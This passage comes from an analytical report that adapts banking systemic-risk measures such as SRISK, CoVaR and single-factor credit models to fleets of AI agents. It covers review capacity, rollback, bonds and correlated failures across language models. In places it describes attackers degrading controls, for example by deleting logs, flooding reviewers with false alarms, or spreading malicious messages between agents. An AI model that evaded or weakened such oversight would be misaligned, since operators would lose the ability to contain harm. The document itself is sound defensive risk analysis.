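To calculate SRISK from MES, an analyst would need to know how much harm the network can absorb, which for a bank is its capital.

### Whether agents have an equivalent of capital

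Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can play this role for agents, because harms lack a common unit, controls are not interchangeable and some harm is irreversible.

The lack of a common unit is the weakest part of the argument. An operator could decide that one exposed customer record counts as a 50-dollar loss, but Nagaraj and Lee object that such a rate hides a value judgement in a constant. Courts and regulators nevertheless set such rates through damages and fines. The difficulty is who chooses the rate and whether others accept it. An operator can at least publish the rate it uses.

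Their second point is that each control limits only some kinds of harm. A bank can use the same dollar to cover a bad loan or a fraud, but an operator can't use spare reviewers to restore a deleted database, or backups to stop a payment. The amount of harm a control removes also varies. Human review stops some fraction of harmful actions, the ability to roll back changes makes each one less severe, and an emergency stop helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

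Coherent risk measures assume that each extra dollar of capital lowers the measured risk by exactly one dollar. Nagaraj and Lee replace this assumption with a weaker one, modelled on a condition that El Karoui and Ravanelli proposed in 2009 for money whose future value is uncertain. In their simulation of a customer-service agent, extra review capacity lowered the 99 percent VaR of financial losses by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 once reviewers could nearly keep up. This decline follows from their assumptions about how reviewers work, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. SRISK's treatment of surpluses shows that bank capital isn't perfectly interchangeable either.

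Irreversibility is the strongest part of the argument and the reason Nagaraj and Lee insist on prevention. They concede that their case for prevention weakens if reviewers can sometimes block irreversible actions. Even when a harm can't be reversed, capital can still compensate creditors and make owners bear the cost of the risks they take.

Nagaraj and Lee's argument rules out a single buffer to cover every kind of harm, but it allows separate buffers against particular kinds. For recoverable financial losses, they report "containment-equivalent capital" of $2,245 for a single agent in their simulation.

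### A set of acceptable controls

In place of a capital requirement, Nagaraj and Lee propose a set-valued risk measure, whose result is a list of all the combinations of controls that would make a deployment acceptable. The operator first sets a limit on the expected shortfall of each kind of harm, and a separate limit on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. For each combination of controls *m*, the analyst then estimates *X*(*m*), the harm that would remain. The measure is

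ρ(*X*) = {*m* : *X*(*m*) meets every limit}.

Mathematicians developed measures of this type for markets in which a firm holds several reserve assets that it cannot freely exchange. In a network of AI agents, the reserves are review, roll-back and restrictions on what an agent may do.

Nagaraj and Lee simulated an agent with two controls, review capacity and reversibility, and varied each from zero to three units. About 53 percent of the combinations were acceptable. The deployment failed when review capacity was below roughly one unit, however much reversibility they added, because some payments were irrevocable. When they made the attacker one and a half times as strong, the acceptable share fell to 38 percent.

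A single risk score could have shown that a deployment failed, but an operator might then have spent the whole budget on better backups, which the set shows would never work. The set also keeps absolute limits separate from trade-offs, whereas a weighted score gives a catastrophe a finite penalty that enough savings elsewhere can outweigh.

The choice of statistic still matters. The simulation above used VaR for the limit on financial losses. When Nagaraj and Lee switched to expected shortfall and kept the limit at 2,500 dollars, the two controls were no longer enough to meet it, and the agent needed a third that removed its ability to make most of the irrevocable transfers.

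An operator could still derive a single number from the set. In a simplified model with all three controls, Nagaraj and Lee calculate that the cheapest acceptable combination costs 8.88 units and includes 2.01 units of review at a cost of 1 each. An operator that matched this combination but had only 1.5 units of review would have a control shortfall of 0.51, the lowest cost of becoming acceptable. Like SRISK, this figure is the gap between what a member has and what it needs. It measures the cost of the missing controls rather than the harm, and it has no finite value if the operator cannot obtain the control it lacks.

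### Comparing reach with containment

Nagaraj and Lee also propose a measure closer in form to SRISK. They adapt it from the liquidity-mismatch index, which Brunnermeier and colleagues introduced in 2014 for banks whose lenders can withdraw money faster than the banks can sell their assets. That index compares the cash a bank could raise with the cash its lenders could demand under each of several market conditions. It does not predict whether a run will occur.

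A bank might own bonds worth 100 and have short-term debts of 80. In a calm market it could sell the bonds for 95, and lenders might withdraw 8, or 10 percent of their money. In a panic the bonds might sell for only 70 while lenders demand 72, or 90 percent. The bank's holdings are the same in both cases, but in the panic it is 2 short of what lenders demand.

The containment-mismatch index replaces withdrawals with the harm an agent could do, and cash with the controls that could prevent or reverse it. For agent *k*, harm of type *j* and stress state *s*,

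*M*_kj(*s*) = *w*ᵉ_kj(*s*) × reach_kj − *w*ᶜ_kj(*s*) × containment_kj.

Reach is the most harm of that type the agent could cause if it used all its access. Containment is how much of that harm controls could prevent or reverse in time. The weight *w*ᵉ is the share of reach that is active in the given state, and it can exceed one if an attacker gains more access. The weight *w*ᶜ is the share of containment that still works, and it lies between zero and one.

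Suppose an agent can alter 10,000 customer records, and its operator can block or undo 12,000 changes in the time available. In thousands of records, with invented weights, the index is:

| State | Active reach | Usable containment | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 | −6.4 |
| Stress | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | +4 |

Under stress, the agent could make 4,000 changes that nobody would block or undo in time, even though it looks safe on paper, where its containment exceeds its reach.

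Nagaraj and Lee calculate the index only for reversible harm, separately for each type. For irreversible harm, they limit the probability instead. They then add up the index across agents and take its expected shortfall over all stress states. Both steps can hide a problem that SRISK's treatment of surpluses would partly reveal.

First, surpluses at some agents can cancel shortfalls at others. If one agent has a mismatch of +4 under stress and another has −4, the total is zero. That total makes sense if both agents rely on the same reviewers and backups, but one company's backups cannot restore another company's records. Unless the agents share their controls, an analyst should count only the positive values, as Brownlees and Engle do, which gives a total of 4.

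Second, calm periods can cancel stressful ones in the average. If the agent in the table is under stress 2 percent of the time, the worst 5 percent of cases consist of two parts stress and three parts calm. The expected shortfall is (2 × 4 + 3 × −6.4)/5 = −2.24, which looks safe. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging gives 1.6.

The index is also hard to reconcile with Nagaraj and Lee's case against capital. They argue that controls do not simply subtract from harm, but the formula subtracts them. They acknowledge that measuring reach and containment in the same unit is an assumption. The result is best read as an approximation, and it will be least accurate when reviewers are overwhelmed, unless the weight *w*ᶜ reflects how much worse their work becomes.

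### Insurance, bonds and spare reviewers

Several arrangements could partly substitute for capital. An insurer, for example, puts a monetary value on different harms by agreeing in advance what it will pay for each. This works well when claims are independent. If 1,000 operators each have a 1 percent chance of a 1 million dollar claim each year, the insurer's expected cost is 10 million, and reserves of 20 million would be enough in more than 99 percent of years. If every claim instead depends on the same flaw in a shared model, the expected cost is still 10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance of owing 1 billion. The insurer would then need capital of its own, and SRISK would be a suitable way to assess whether it had enough.

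A bond is money that an operator deposits before it deploys agents and forfeits if they cause harm. Bonds resemble capital more closely than insurance does, because the money is already there when the crisis begins. They would also allow a version of SRISK for operators:

operator shortfall = expected claims in a network-wide incident − bond − insurance that would still pay.

If a system-wide incident led to claims of 3 million dollars against an operator with a bond of 2 million and insurance that would pay 0.75 million, the operator would be 0.25 million short. This shortfall covers only harms that the operator can compensate with money. Few networks have a record of such incidents, so estimating the claims would require a scenario.

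Spare review capacity is different because it can stop harm before it occurs. Suppose a team can review 200 actions an hour and normally receives 120. In a network-wide incident, it receives 600, which is 400 more than it can review. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful actions they examine, as Nagaraj and Lee assume in their simulation. In a normal hour they can examine every action, so they catch 90 percent of the harmful ones. In the incident they can examine only a third, so if they choose at random they catch 30 percent. Like capital, spare reviewers can cover many agents, but only if they understand the work and the agents don't all need them at once.

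### Measuring reach and containment

Nagaraj and Lee say that an operator can observe reach and containment from how it has set up its agents, without waiting for incidents. This is plausible for reach. An agent that may pay up to 1,000 dollars at a time, makes at most 50 payments an hour and works for two hours between checks can misdirect up to 100,000 dollars. The same method works for counting the records its login can open or the systems it can change.

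Such a count covers only the access the operator knows about. An attacker might activate permissions the agent never uses, or use one agent to instruct another. Bank regulators face a similar problem with undrawn credit lines, and use a conversion factor to estimate how much borrowers will draw before they default. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a comparable factor for agents. Security testers could estimate it by attacking an isolated copy of the network and recording how much access they gain.

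Adding up reach across agents can also count the same harm several times. If ten agents can each alter the same 10,000 records, their reach sums to 100,000, even though only 10,000 records can be damaged. An analyst would need to list the records and accounts behind each figure and count each one once.

Containment is harder to determine from a system's configuration, because a backup may not be restored in time. Operators could run drills in which staff plant harmful actions in a test system and record how many of them reviewers stop. For the actions reviewers miss, Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. If staff detect 80 percent of these actions in time and repair three-quarters of the ones they detect, recoverability is 60 percent.

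The stress weights are the least certain part of the index. A drill run in calm conditions measures containment only in those conditions, but an attacker may delete logs and flood reviewers with false alarms. In their simulation, Nagaraj and Lee assume that an attack lowers recoverability from 85 percent to 25 percent, but they have no operating data to support either figure. An operator could replace these assumptions with its own results by repeating the drill while reviewers are busy and part of the monitoring is switched off. It would have to repeat this drill whenever it changed the agents' permissions or controls.

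## How well CoVaR and SRISK have performed in tests

A supervisor might use CoVaR or SRISK to rank the members of the system by how vulnerable or dangerous they are, to give early warning of a crisis, or to estimate how large the losses will be. Economists have tested the measures on all three tasks, using more than a century of American financial data, and the measures have done best at ranking.

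Nobody can observe how much one bank contributed to a crisis, even afterwards, as Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*. Researchers therefore test these measures by checking whether banks with high scores went on to lose money, lose deposits or fail. Passing such a test shows that a measure can find vulnerable banks, but not whether those banks harmed others.

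### Ranking banks in a crisis

The designers first tested the measures on the crisis that had prompted them. Brownlees and Engle reported that SRISK placed Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005. By the end of September 2008, all five had failed or nearly failed. But a measure designed after a crisis may fit that crisis unusually well, so older panics are a fairer test.

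Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2018), in *Back to the Future*, collected share prices and balance sheets for New York banks from 1866 to 1933, a period with eight panics. For most of that time there was no federal deposit insurance, so depositors withdrew their money from the banks they thought most likely to fail, and the fall in a bank's deposits shows how badly it suffered. The researchers calculated CoVaR and SRISK one to six months before each panic. In six of the eight panics, banks' rankings on these measures correlated significantly with the deposits they then lost. During recessions, the measures still helped to explain the losses after adjusting for each bank's size, debt, volatility, VaR and beta (how strongly its shares move with the market), but they had little or no predictive power during expansions.

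*Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2025) covers 21 episodes of financial stress, from the stock market crash of 1903–04 to the bank failures of 2023. Acharya helped develop MES and SRISK, and Brunnermeier helped develop CoVaR, so the paper is a defence of the measures by their designers, though it uses far more data than their original tests. It uses each firm's scores for the quarter before an episode began. Firms with higher scores generally had more volatile shares and lower returns than other firms in the same episode.

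ΔCoVaR was most informative in severe crises. In the Great Depression and the 2007–08 crisis, a one-percentage-point higher ΔCoVaR was associated with about 2.95 points more volatility. In milder episodes, the figure was 0.14 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even so, the scores leave most of the differences between banks unexplained. The best model using market data explained 4.3 percent of the differences in volatility within an episode and 1 percent of the differences in returns. A model that used only profits, funding and growth from the banks' accounts explained slightly less of both.

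The measures look better at identifying banks that will fail within a year. Of 1,131 listed American banks between 1959 and 2023, 51 failed or needed assistance from the deposit insurer. The table gives the probability that a bank about to fail had a higher predicted risk than a bank that survived. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Accuracy one year ahead |
|---|---|
| SRISK relative to the bank's market value | 0.91 |
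| Leverage (assets relative to the market value of equity) | 0.88 |
| MES and leverage, weighted separately | 0.87 |
| Profits, funding and growth from the accounts | 0.85 |

Leverage alone achieves most of SRISK's accuracy, so the estimate of how a bank would fare in a crash adds only a little. Over three and five years, the model based on accounting data predicts failure better than any of the measures based on market data. Acharya and colleagues got the best results at every horizon by combining accounting and market data.

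Because failures are rare, even a measure with an accuracy of 0.91 produces many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 banks will fail next year. At that accuracy, a supervisor who wanted to catch four of them would typically also have to flag about 150 healthy banks. The list would help the supervisor decide which banks to examine, but it would be a poor basis for closing any of them.

### What the measures add to simpler statistics

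Benoit and colleagues analysed MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR within a single model of share returns, in which correlation captures all the dependence between a firm and the market. In this model, MES equals the firm's beta times the market's expected shortfall. The market's expected shortfall is the same for every firm, so MES ranks firms in the same order as beta, which investors had used for decades. A firm's ΔCoVaR is proportional to its own VaR.

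"A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures" compared MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR for large American financial institutions between 2000 and 2010. MES closely followed beta, SRISK followed the size of a firm's liabilities, and ΔCoVaR followed VaR. Single-factor models explained between 83 and 100 percent of the variation in the measures. The three measures also ranked institutions differently, and on most days no institution appeared in the top ten of all three.

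The result for ΔCoVaR is compatible with Adrian and Brunnermeier's finding of only a weak relationship between ΔCoVaR and VaR, because they compared different firms, each with its own regression slope. ΔCoVaR can therefore help a supervisor compare banks. But each bank's slope is constant, so following one bank's ΔCoVaR from month to month adds little to following its VaR.

Historical evidence partly counters this criticism, since Brownlees and colleagues found that CoVaR and SRISK added information to the simpler statistics. But they also found that VaR alone was an adequate guide, and that size correlated with deposit losses about as well as the newer measures. Leverage did not predict which banks would suffer runs before 1933, although it was useful for predicting failures after 1959.

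The obvious simple statistics for AI agents are each agent's error rate, number of actions and breadth of permissions. An agent version of CoVaR or MES would be worth the extra data it needs only if it ranked agents better than these statistics do.

### When a riskier bank scores as safer

Löffler and Raupach (2018), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Systemic Risk Measures*, identify ordinary cases in which a change in a bank's risk, size or contagiousness makes the system riskier but lowers the bank's measured contribution to systemic risk.

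An invented example with normally distributed losses shows how this can happen. A bank makes up 5 percent of the financial system. One part of its losses follows the market and the other is specific to the bank, each with a standard deviation of 3 percent. The rest of the system's losses only follow the market. The bank then enters a risky new business, which doubles the standard deviation of the bank-specific part to 6 percent.

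| At the 95% level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System's VaR | 4.94% | 4.96% |
| Bank's own VaR | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Bank's ΔCoVaR | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Bank's MES | 6.5% | 7.4% |

The bank becomes much riskier and the system slightly riskier, yet the bank's ΔCoVaR falls by more than a quarter. The bank now has more bad weeks for reasons of its own, so a bad week there is weaker evidence of trouble elsewhere. MES moves in the right direction in this example. An agent's ΔCoVaR could fall in the same way if its operator gave it an unreliable new tool that caused random errors.

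Löffler and Raupach also find that a change in one bank's risk can raise its competitors' scores by more than its own. Their earlier paper, *Robustness and informativeness of systemic risk measures*, reports that the measures give conflicting signals about banks that spread losses and banks that receive them, which is a serious weakness for anyone trying to find the source of a failure. Benoit, Colliard and colleagues (2015) write in *Where the Risks Lie* that measures based on market data have no direct connection to any particular theory of systemic risk, so a supervisor cannot tell from a high score alone what to fix.

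### Warning of a crisis

To give early warning, a measure must rise for the system as a whole before a crisis, but price-based measures tend to be low then, a problem Crockett described. In Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret's data, non-banks with a higher ΔCoVaR went on to have less volatile shares when all episodes were pooled. A higher ΔCoVaR preceded higher volatility only when firms were compared within the same episode. SRISK and leverage avoid this problem because high leverage tends to precede volatile markets.

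In the first version of their study, the measures' designers, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), concluded that the measures could predict stress over time as well as across firms. The 2025 version, whose data start in 1895 instead of 1927, drops the claim about prediction over time. It describes the measures as effective at ranking institutions "rather than aggregate outcomes" and says the study does not aim to forecast crises.

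The New York data support the same conclusion. Brownlees and colleagues averaged the banks' scores and tried to predict falls in total deposits one to three months ahead. They found weak evidence that changes in average CoVaR and SRISK predicted these falls, but none during economic expansions. The simpler risk measures gave no significant signal.

Brownlees and Engle had earlier reached a more favourable result, finding that increases in total SRISK gave early warning of falling industrial production and rising unemployment. However, their data came from a period dominated by one crisis, which began in the financial system.

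In *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016) examined 19 measures of systemic risk for the United States and Europe over several decades. They tested how changes in each measure were related to the distribution of later shocks to industrial production and other economic indicators. Testing the distribution suits systemic risk because a measure may help to predict the worst outcomes even if it does not predict average growth. Individually, the measures did not forecast downturns well, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Giglio and colleagues then combined the measures into an index, which did better and predicted economic shocks in data they had not used to build it.

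The index predicted only downturns. According to Chicago Booth's *How to forecast an economic meltdown*, financial stress can turn a modest downturn into a recession, but calm in the financial sector does not predict a boom.

### Estimating the size of the loss

Brownlees and colleagues compared SRISK with banks' actual capital shortfalls in the New York panics and found that it was biased in every case except the Great Depression. They had assumed a 10 percent fall in the market, and they expect SRISK to be accurate only when the assumed fall matches the actual one.

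The earlier example bank, with debt of 900 and equity of 100, would be 16.8 short of capital if it lost 40 percent of its equity and 44.4 short if it lost 70 percent. A deeper crisis than expected might therefore more than double the capital banks need without changing their ranking.

An analyst can test a VaR forecast by counting how often losses exceed it. A CoVaR forecast is harder to test because it depends on two estimates, the institution's VaR and its relationship with the system. If the VaR is too low, the analyst will classify too many ordinary days as days of distress. The system's losses on those days will be mild, so a correct model of the relationship will look too pessimistic. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) points out that an analyst who sees such a deviation cannot tell which estimate caused it. Fissler and Hoga (2021), in *Backtesting Systemic Risk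 Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, propose scoring the VaR and CoVaR forecasts jointly instead of testing CoVaR alone.

The choice of statistical model adds uncertainty. *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016) compared the models that analysts use to forecast market and systemic risk. The models gave similar readings in calm periods but diverged sharply during market distress. In an earlier version, Danielsson and colleagues (2014) say there is no obvious way to identify the best model at such times. Agreement between models in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence that any of them will be right in a crisis. The same would apply if the operator of an agent network had compared several models only on logs from quiet months.

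### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic Bank failed on May 1. *SVB and Beyond*, by Acharya, Richardson and colleagues, attributes the failures to runs by uninsured depositors. The banks had invested deposits in long-term securities, and depositors lost confidence in this business model after interest rates rose.

All three 2023 bank failures are among the 51 that Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret studied. On average, MES began to rise eight quarters before a failing bank's last regulatory report, exposure-ΔCoVaR seven quarters and ΔCoVaR six. By the final quarter, SRISK relative to market value was almost two standard deviations above its level ten years earlier. These averages cover six decades of failures, so we cannot tell from them whether the three banks followed the pattern.

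The 2023 bank failures may not have shown the measures at their best, which work better in severe crises. These failures barely affected the stock and bond markets. Between January and May 2023, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds rose by 0.15 percentage points, compared with 6.44 points in the 2007–08 crisis. The S&P 500 share index rose by 2.5 percent. SRISK, as Acharya and colleagues calculate it, estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the stock market fell by 40 percent in six months, but the three banks failed without any such fall.

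A version of SRISK based on rising interest rates would have been closer to what happened. Researchers could have built one the way CRISK was built, but they would have had to choose that shock in advance. Operators of AI agents also have to choose which shock to measure. A score based on outages at a model provider may rank agents well for the next outage but not for a malicious message that spreads between them.

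### Testing the measures on agents

An agent version of CoVaR or SRISK would start with less validation than the original. Acharya and colleagues normally used ten years of a firm's price history and accepted no less than three. They also had dates for every crisis and official lists of failed banks, whereas an agent network may have only a few months of logs.

How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose that a network of 500 agents suffers one large outage.

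| Task | What a test would compare | Observations from one outage |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Each agent's earlier score with the harm it later suffered | Up to 500 |
| Warning | The network's score before the outage with its score at other times | 1 |
| Sizing | The predicted total harm with the actual total | 1 |

Finance has the same imbalance. Acharya and colleagues had 11,636 firm observations for testing rankings by ΔCoVaR and MES, but only 21 episodes. Ranking is therefore the task operators could test soonest. The figure of 500 is still a maximum. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, their outcomes will be nearly identical, leaving little for a ranking to predict.

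With so few incidents, a useless warning signal can look good by chance. An alarm that is on at random a quarter of the time has a one in sixteen chance of being on before both of two incidents. If an analyst tries twenty such alarms, all independent of each other, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one will have been on before both incidents. An operator should therefore choose the signal before the incidents occur, or test it on incidents in other networks.

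A measure can also become less useful as the network changes, as has happened in banking. Brownlees and colleagues describe how American banks changed their funding after each wave of regulation, which made older warning signs obsolete. In the 1850s, the quality of the bonds behind a bank's notes helped identify risky banks, and later in the century the share of its funding that came from deposits did. Neither indicator would have helped in 2008. Share prices remained informative, they argue, because shareholders always stood to lose money and had a reason to watch for new risks. Agent logs contain no comparable judgment from people with money at stake. Error rates and permission counts resemble the older banking indicators, and may stop being useful when developers change how agents work.

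Operators could gather more evidence by repeatedly introducing a fault into a test copy of the network. If the copy behaves like the original, this would show whether the scores rank agents correctly for that fault and whether the predicted harm is about the right size. It would show little about whether the scores give early warning, because the operator decides when the fault occurs.

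## Shared models as a common exposure

CoVaR and SRISK rank the members of a system, but a ranking is of little use when all the members fail together because they depend on the same thing. An evaluator then needs to know how much harm the shared dependency could cause, and whether adding members or making them more varied would reduce it. Banks face the same question with loans, because a recession can make thousands of unconnected borrowers default at once.

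### Why large loan portfolios stay risky

The standard answer in banking is the single-factor credit model, which Nagaraj and Lee take from Vasicek (2002) and Gordy (2003). It gives each borrower *i* a score:

√*r* × *F* + √(1 − *r*) × ε_i.

*F* is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and ε_i is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between any two borrowers' scores is *r*, which lies between 0 and 1. A borrower defaults when its score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets so that the overall chance of default is *p*.

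For any given state of the economy, the defaults are independent of one another. In a very large portfolio the borrowers' own luck therefore averages out, and the share who default settles at

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*r* × *F*)/√(1 − *r*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Suppose *p* is 2 percent and *r* is 0.2. In a year with an average economy, 1.1 percent of borrowers default. The share rises to 12.9 percent in the worst year in a hundred and 22.6 percent in the worst year in a thousand. If *r* were zero, 2 percent would default every year. The bank cannot reduce the 22.6 percent by lending to more people, because the new borrowers depend on the same economy. International capital rules for banks use this model and base capital requirements on the one-in-a-thousand year.

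### One model behind many agents

Nagaraj and Lee use the same equation to simulate attacks on AI agents. *F* represents the level of hostile activity, each session has a 3 percent chance of being attacked, and *r* is 0.55. They then calculate the containment-equivalent capital per agent for recoverable financial losses.

| Simulated group | Per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
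| 256 agents on one model | $782 |
| Expected loss, for comparison | $59 |

The paper's claim that agents on one model earn no diversification credit overstates its result. The figure falls by 65 percent as the number of agents rises from one to 256, compared with 93 percent for independent agents. The credit would be zero only if the agents always failed together.

Their theorem on common shocks uses a simpler model, in which the harm from agent *k* is

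*L*_k = *a*_k × *J* + ξ_k.

*J* is the common shock, such as a faulty model update. It equals *M* with probability *p* and is otherwise zero. The loading *a*_k is the agent's exposure to the shock, and averages 1 across agents. The agent's own harm, ξ_k, has mean μ and is independent of the other agents' harm. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent tends to

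*M* × *p*/(1 − τ) + μ,

provided that *p* is no larger than 1 − τ.

For example, a shock of 100 has a probability of 2 percent, the tail level is 95 percent and the mean own harm is 1. Two of the worst five cases in a hundred contain the shock and average 101, and the other three average 1. The expected shortfall is (2 × 101 + 3 × 1)/5 = 41, although the expected harm is 3. The table shows how quickly the average approaches this limit if each agent's own harm follows an exponential distribution.

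| Number of agents | Expected shortfall without the shock | With the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 43.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 41.0 |

These figures are per agent, so the total grows with the number of agents. For 1,000 agents, the expected shortfall is about 41,000. VaR at the same confidence level is about 1 per agent in a large group, because the shock occurs in fewer than one case in twenty.

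The proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. The harm specific to each agent averages out across the fleet, but the shared shock doesn't because it is the same for every agent. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real flaw would reach every agent on a model, or how likely such a flaw is. Nagaraj and Lee admit that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none, which makes the most important number the hardest to estimate.

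An obvious remedy is to use several models. Suppose an operator divides the agents equally among models that each have their own independent shock, still of size 100 and still with a probability of 2 percent. Expected harm stays at 3, and the expected shortfall in a large group becomes:

| Number of models | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 101 |
| 2 | 41 | 53 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 28.8 |
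| 10 | 14.4 | 21.9 |

Adding a second model makes no difference at the 95 percent level. Shocks hit half as many agents but occur about twice as often, and they all still fall within the worst 5 percent of cases. The benefit appears at the 99 percent level, so an operator who looks only at the 95 percent level could wrongly conclude that a second model is pointless. The table also assumes that different models fail independently, which researchers can check.

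### How often different models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 models. They compared pairs only on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, so that two accurate models would not count as similar merely for being right. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42.3 percent of the time, against 12.7 percent for random choice.

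On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. An operator who replaces several weak models with several strong ones may therefore have fewer failures, but more of them may coincide.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because two unrelated models may both choose a wrong option that is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how often two models would agree given their error rates and the general appeal of each wrong option, then measuring how far actual agreement exceeds that estimate. For an operator, though, how often models fail together matters more than why, and a tempting mistake that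 every model makes is also a common shock.

Kim and colleagues also tested how correlation affects decisions. They had 20 models rate résumés, and simulated firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap is not necessarily all due to error. In a related simulation, firms hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their similarity.

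Averaging the answers of several models reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If *n* models have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging leaves a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n* of the variance of a single model's error, which never falls below ρ however many models are added. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models removes only 15 percent of the variance, compared with 53 percent at 0.2, the midpoint of the human range.

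Asking a different model diversifies errors more than asking the same model again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, across a set of estimation questions, errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from one small model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. Repeated answers to the same question varied almost independently around the model's average answer. This matches the structure of the single-factor model, with the question in place of the economy.

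Correlation also varies widely between studies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a cluster of models whose deviations correlated at 0.90 on average over 62 tasks, but a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.74 for models from the same two families. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither figure is a general property of the two developers' models. An operator would have to measure correlation on its own tasks.

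Even well-measured correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models might each be wrong on half of all questions, with each pair wrong together on a quarter. If the models are independent, all three fail on 12.5 percent of questions. The same individual and pairwise rates can also occur when the number of wrong models is always zero or two, in which case all three never fail together, or when it is always one or three, in which case they all fail on 25 percent of questions.

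Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and tests the single-factor model on 67 language models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. Chen estimated an average correlation of 0.78 between the language models' underlying scores on mathematics problems. The single-factor model predicted from this that all 67 would fail on 2.1 percent of problems, but they all failed on 5.2 percent. Using a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. Chen concludes that all the language models fail together on some problems in a way that pairwise correlations cannot capture.

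The 5.2 percent is only 17 of 330 problems, and Chen's 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4. Any problem with a faulty answer key would inflate the count, because every model would appear to miss it. Even so, a single-factor model fitted to pairs of agents would underestimate how often joint failure occurs, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

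Voting among models is a weak defence when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

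All these tests give every model the same question, whereas deployed agents usually work on different tasks. Two agents with the same weakness do no joint harm unless something triggers it in both at about the same time, and a wrong answer in an exam is not a harmful action. The studies therefore show that different models share weaknesses, but don't estimate the probability *p* of a common shock. Attack tests would come closer to estimating *p* by recording how often a malicious message that works on one model also works on the others.

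Agents can also share an exposure through the information they receive. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets with trading agents built on language models, and found that agents built on more capable models were more correlated with each other. When the agents worked from the same misleading information, the market could become less stable than one with only uninformed traders. Adding a second model would not remove this exposure if all of an operator's agents still read the same faulty data feed.

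### What a concentration index can show

Regulators often measure dependence on a few suppliers with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. If 60 percent of agents run on one model, 30 percent on another and 10 percent on a third, the index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Its inverse, about 2.2, is the number of equally popular models that would give the same score. Nagaraj and Lee would use an index of this type, covering shared models, prompts and tools, as one of the indicators for projecting a fleet's risk. An operator can calculate it from an inventory of its agents.

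The index treats any two models with different names as completely different. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. If half of all agents used one of these models and half used the other, the index would be 0.5, but the true figure would be close to 1.

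An analyst could correct for this by adding up *s*_i × *s*_j × ρ_ij over all pairs of models, including each model paired with itself, where *s* is a model's share and ρ_ij is the correlation between two models' errors (1 for a model paired with itself). For two models with equal shares, the sum is 0.56 at a correlation of 0.12 and 0.87 at 0.74, the two figures for Claude and Gemini. The correction has the same weakness that Chen identified because it uses only pairs.

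The index can also miss risks because of what the operator counts. If a network uses five models equally but gives every agent the same payment tool, the index is 0.2 for models and 1 for tools, and averaging the two would hide the more serious dependency. Counting all agents equally can also mislead. If 90 agents that draft memos use one model and 10 agents that make payments use another, the first model dominates the index, but a fault in the second can do more damage. Weighting each agent by its reach would fix this.

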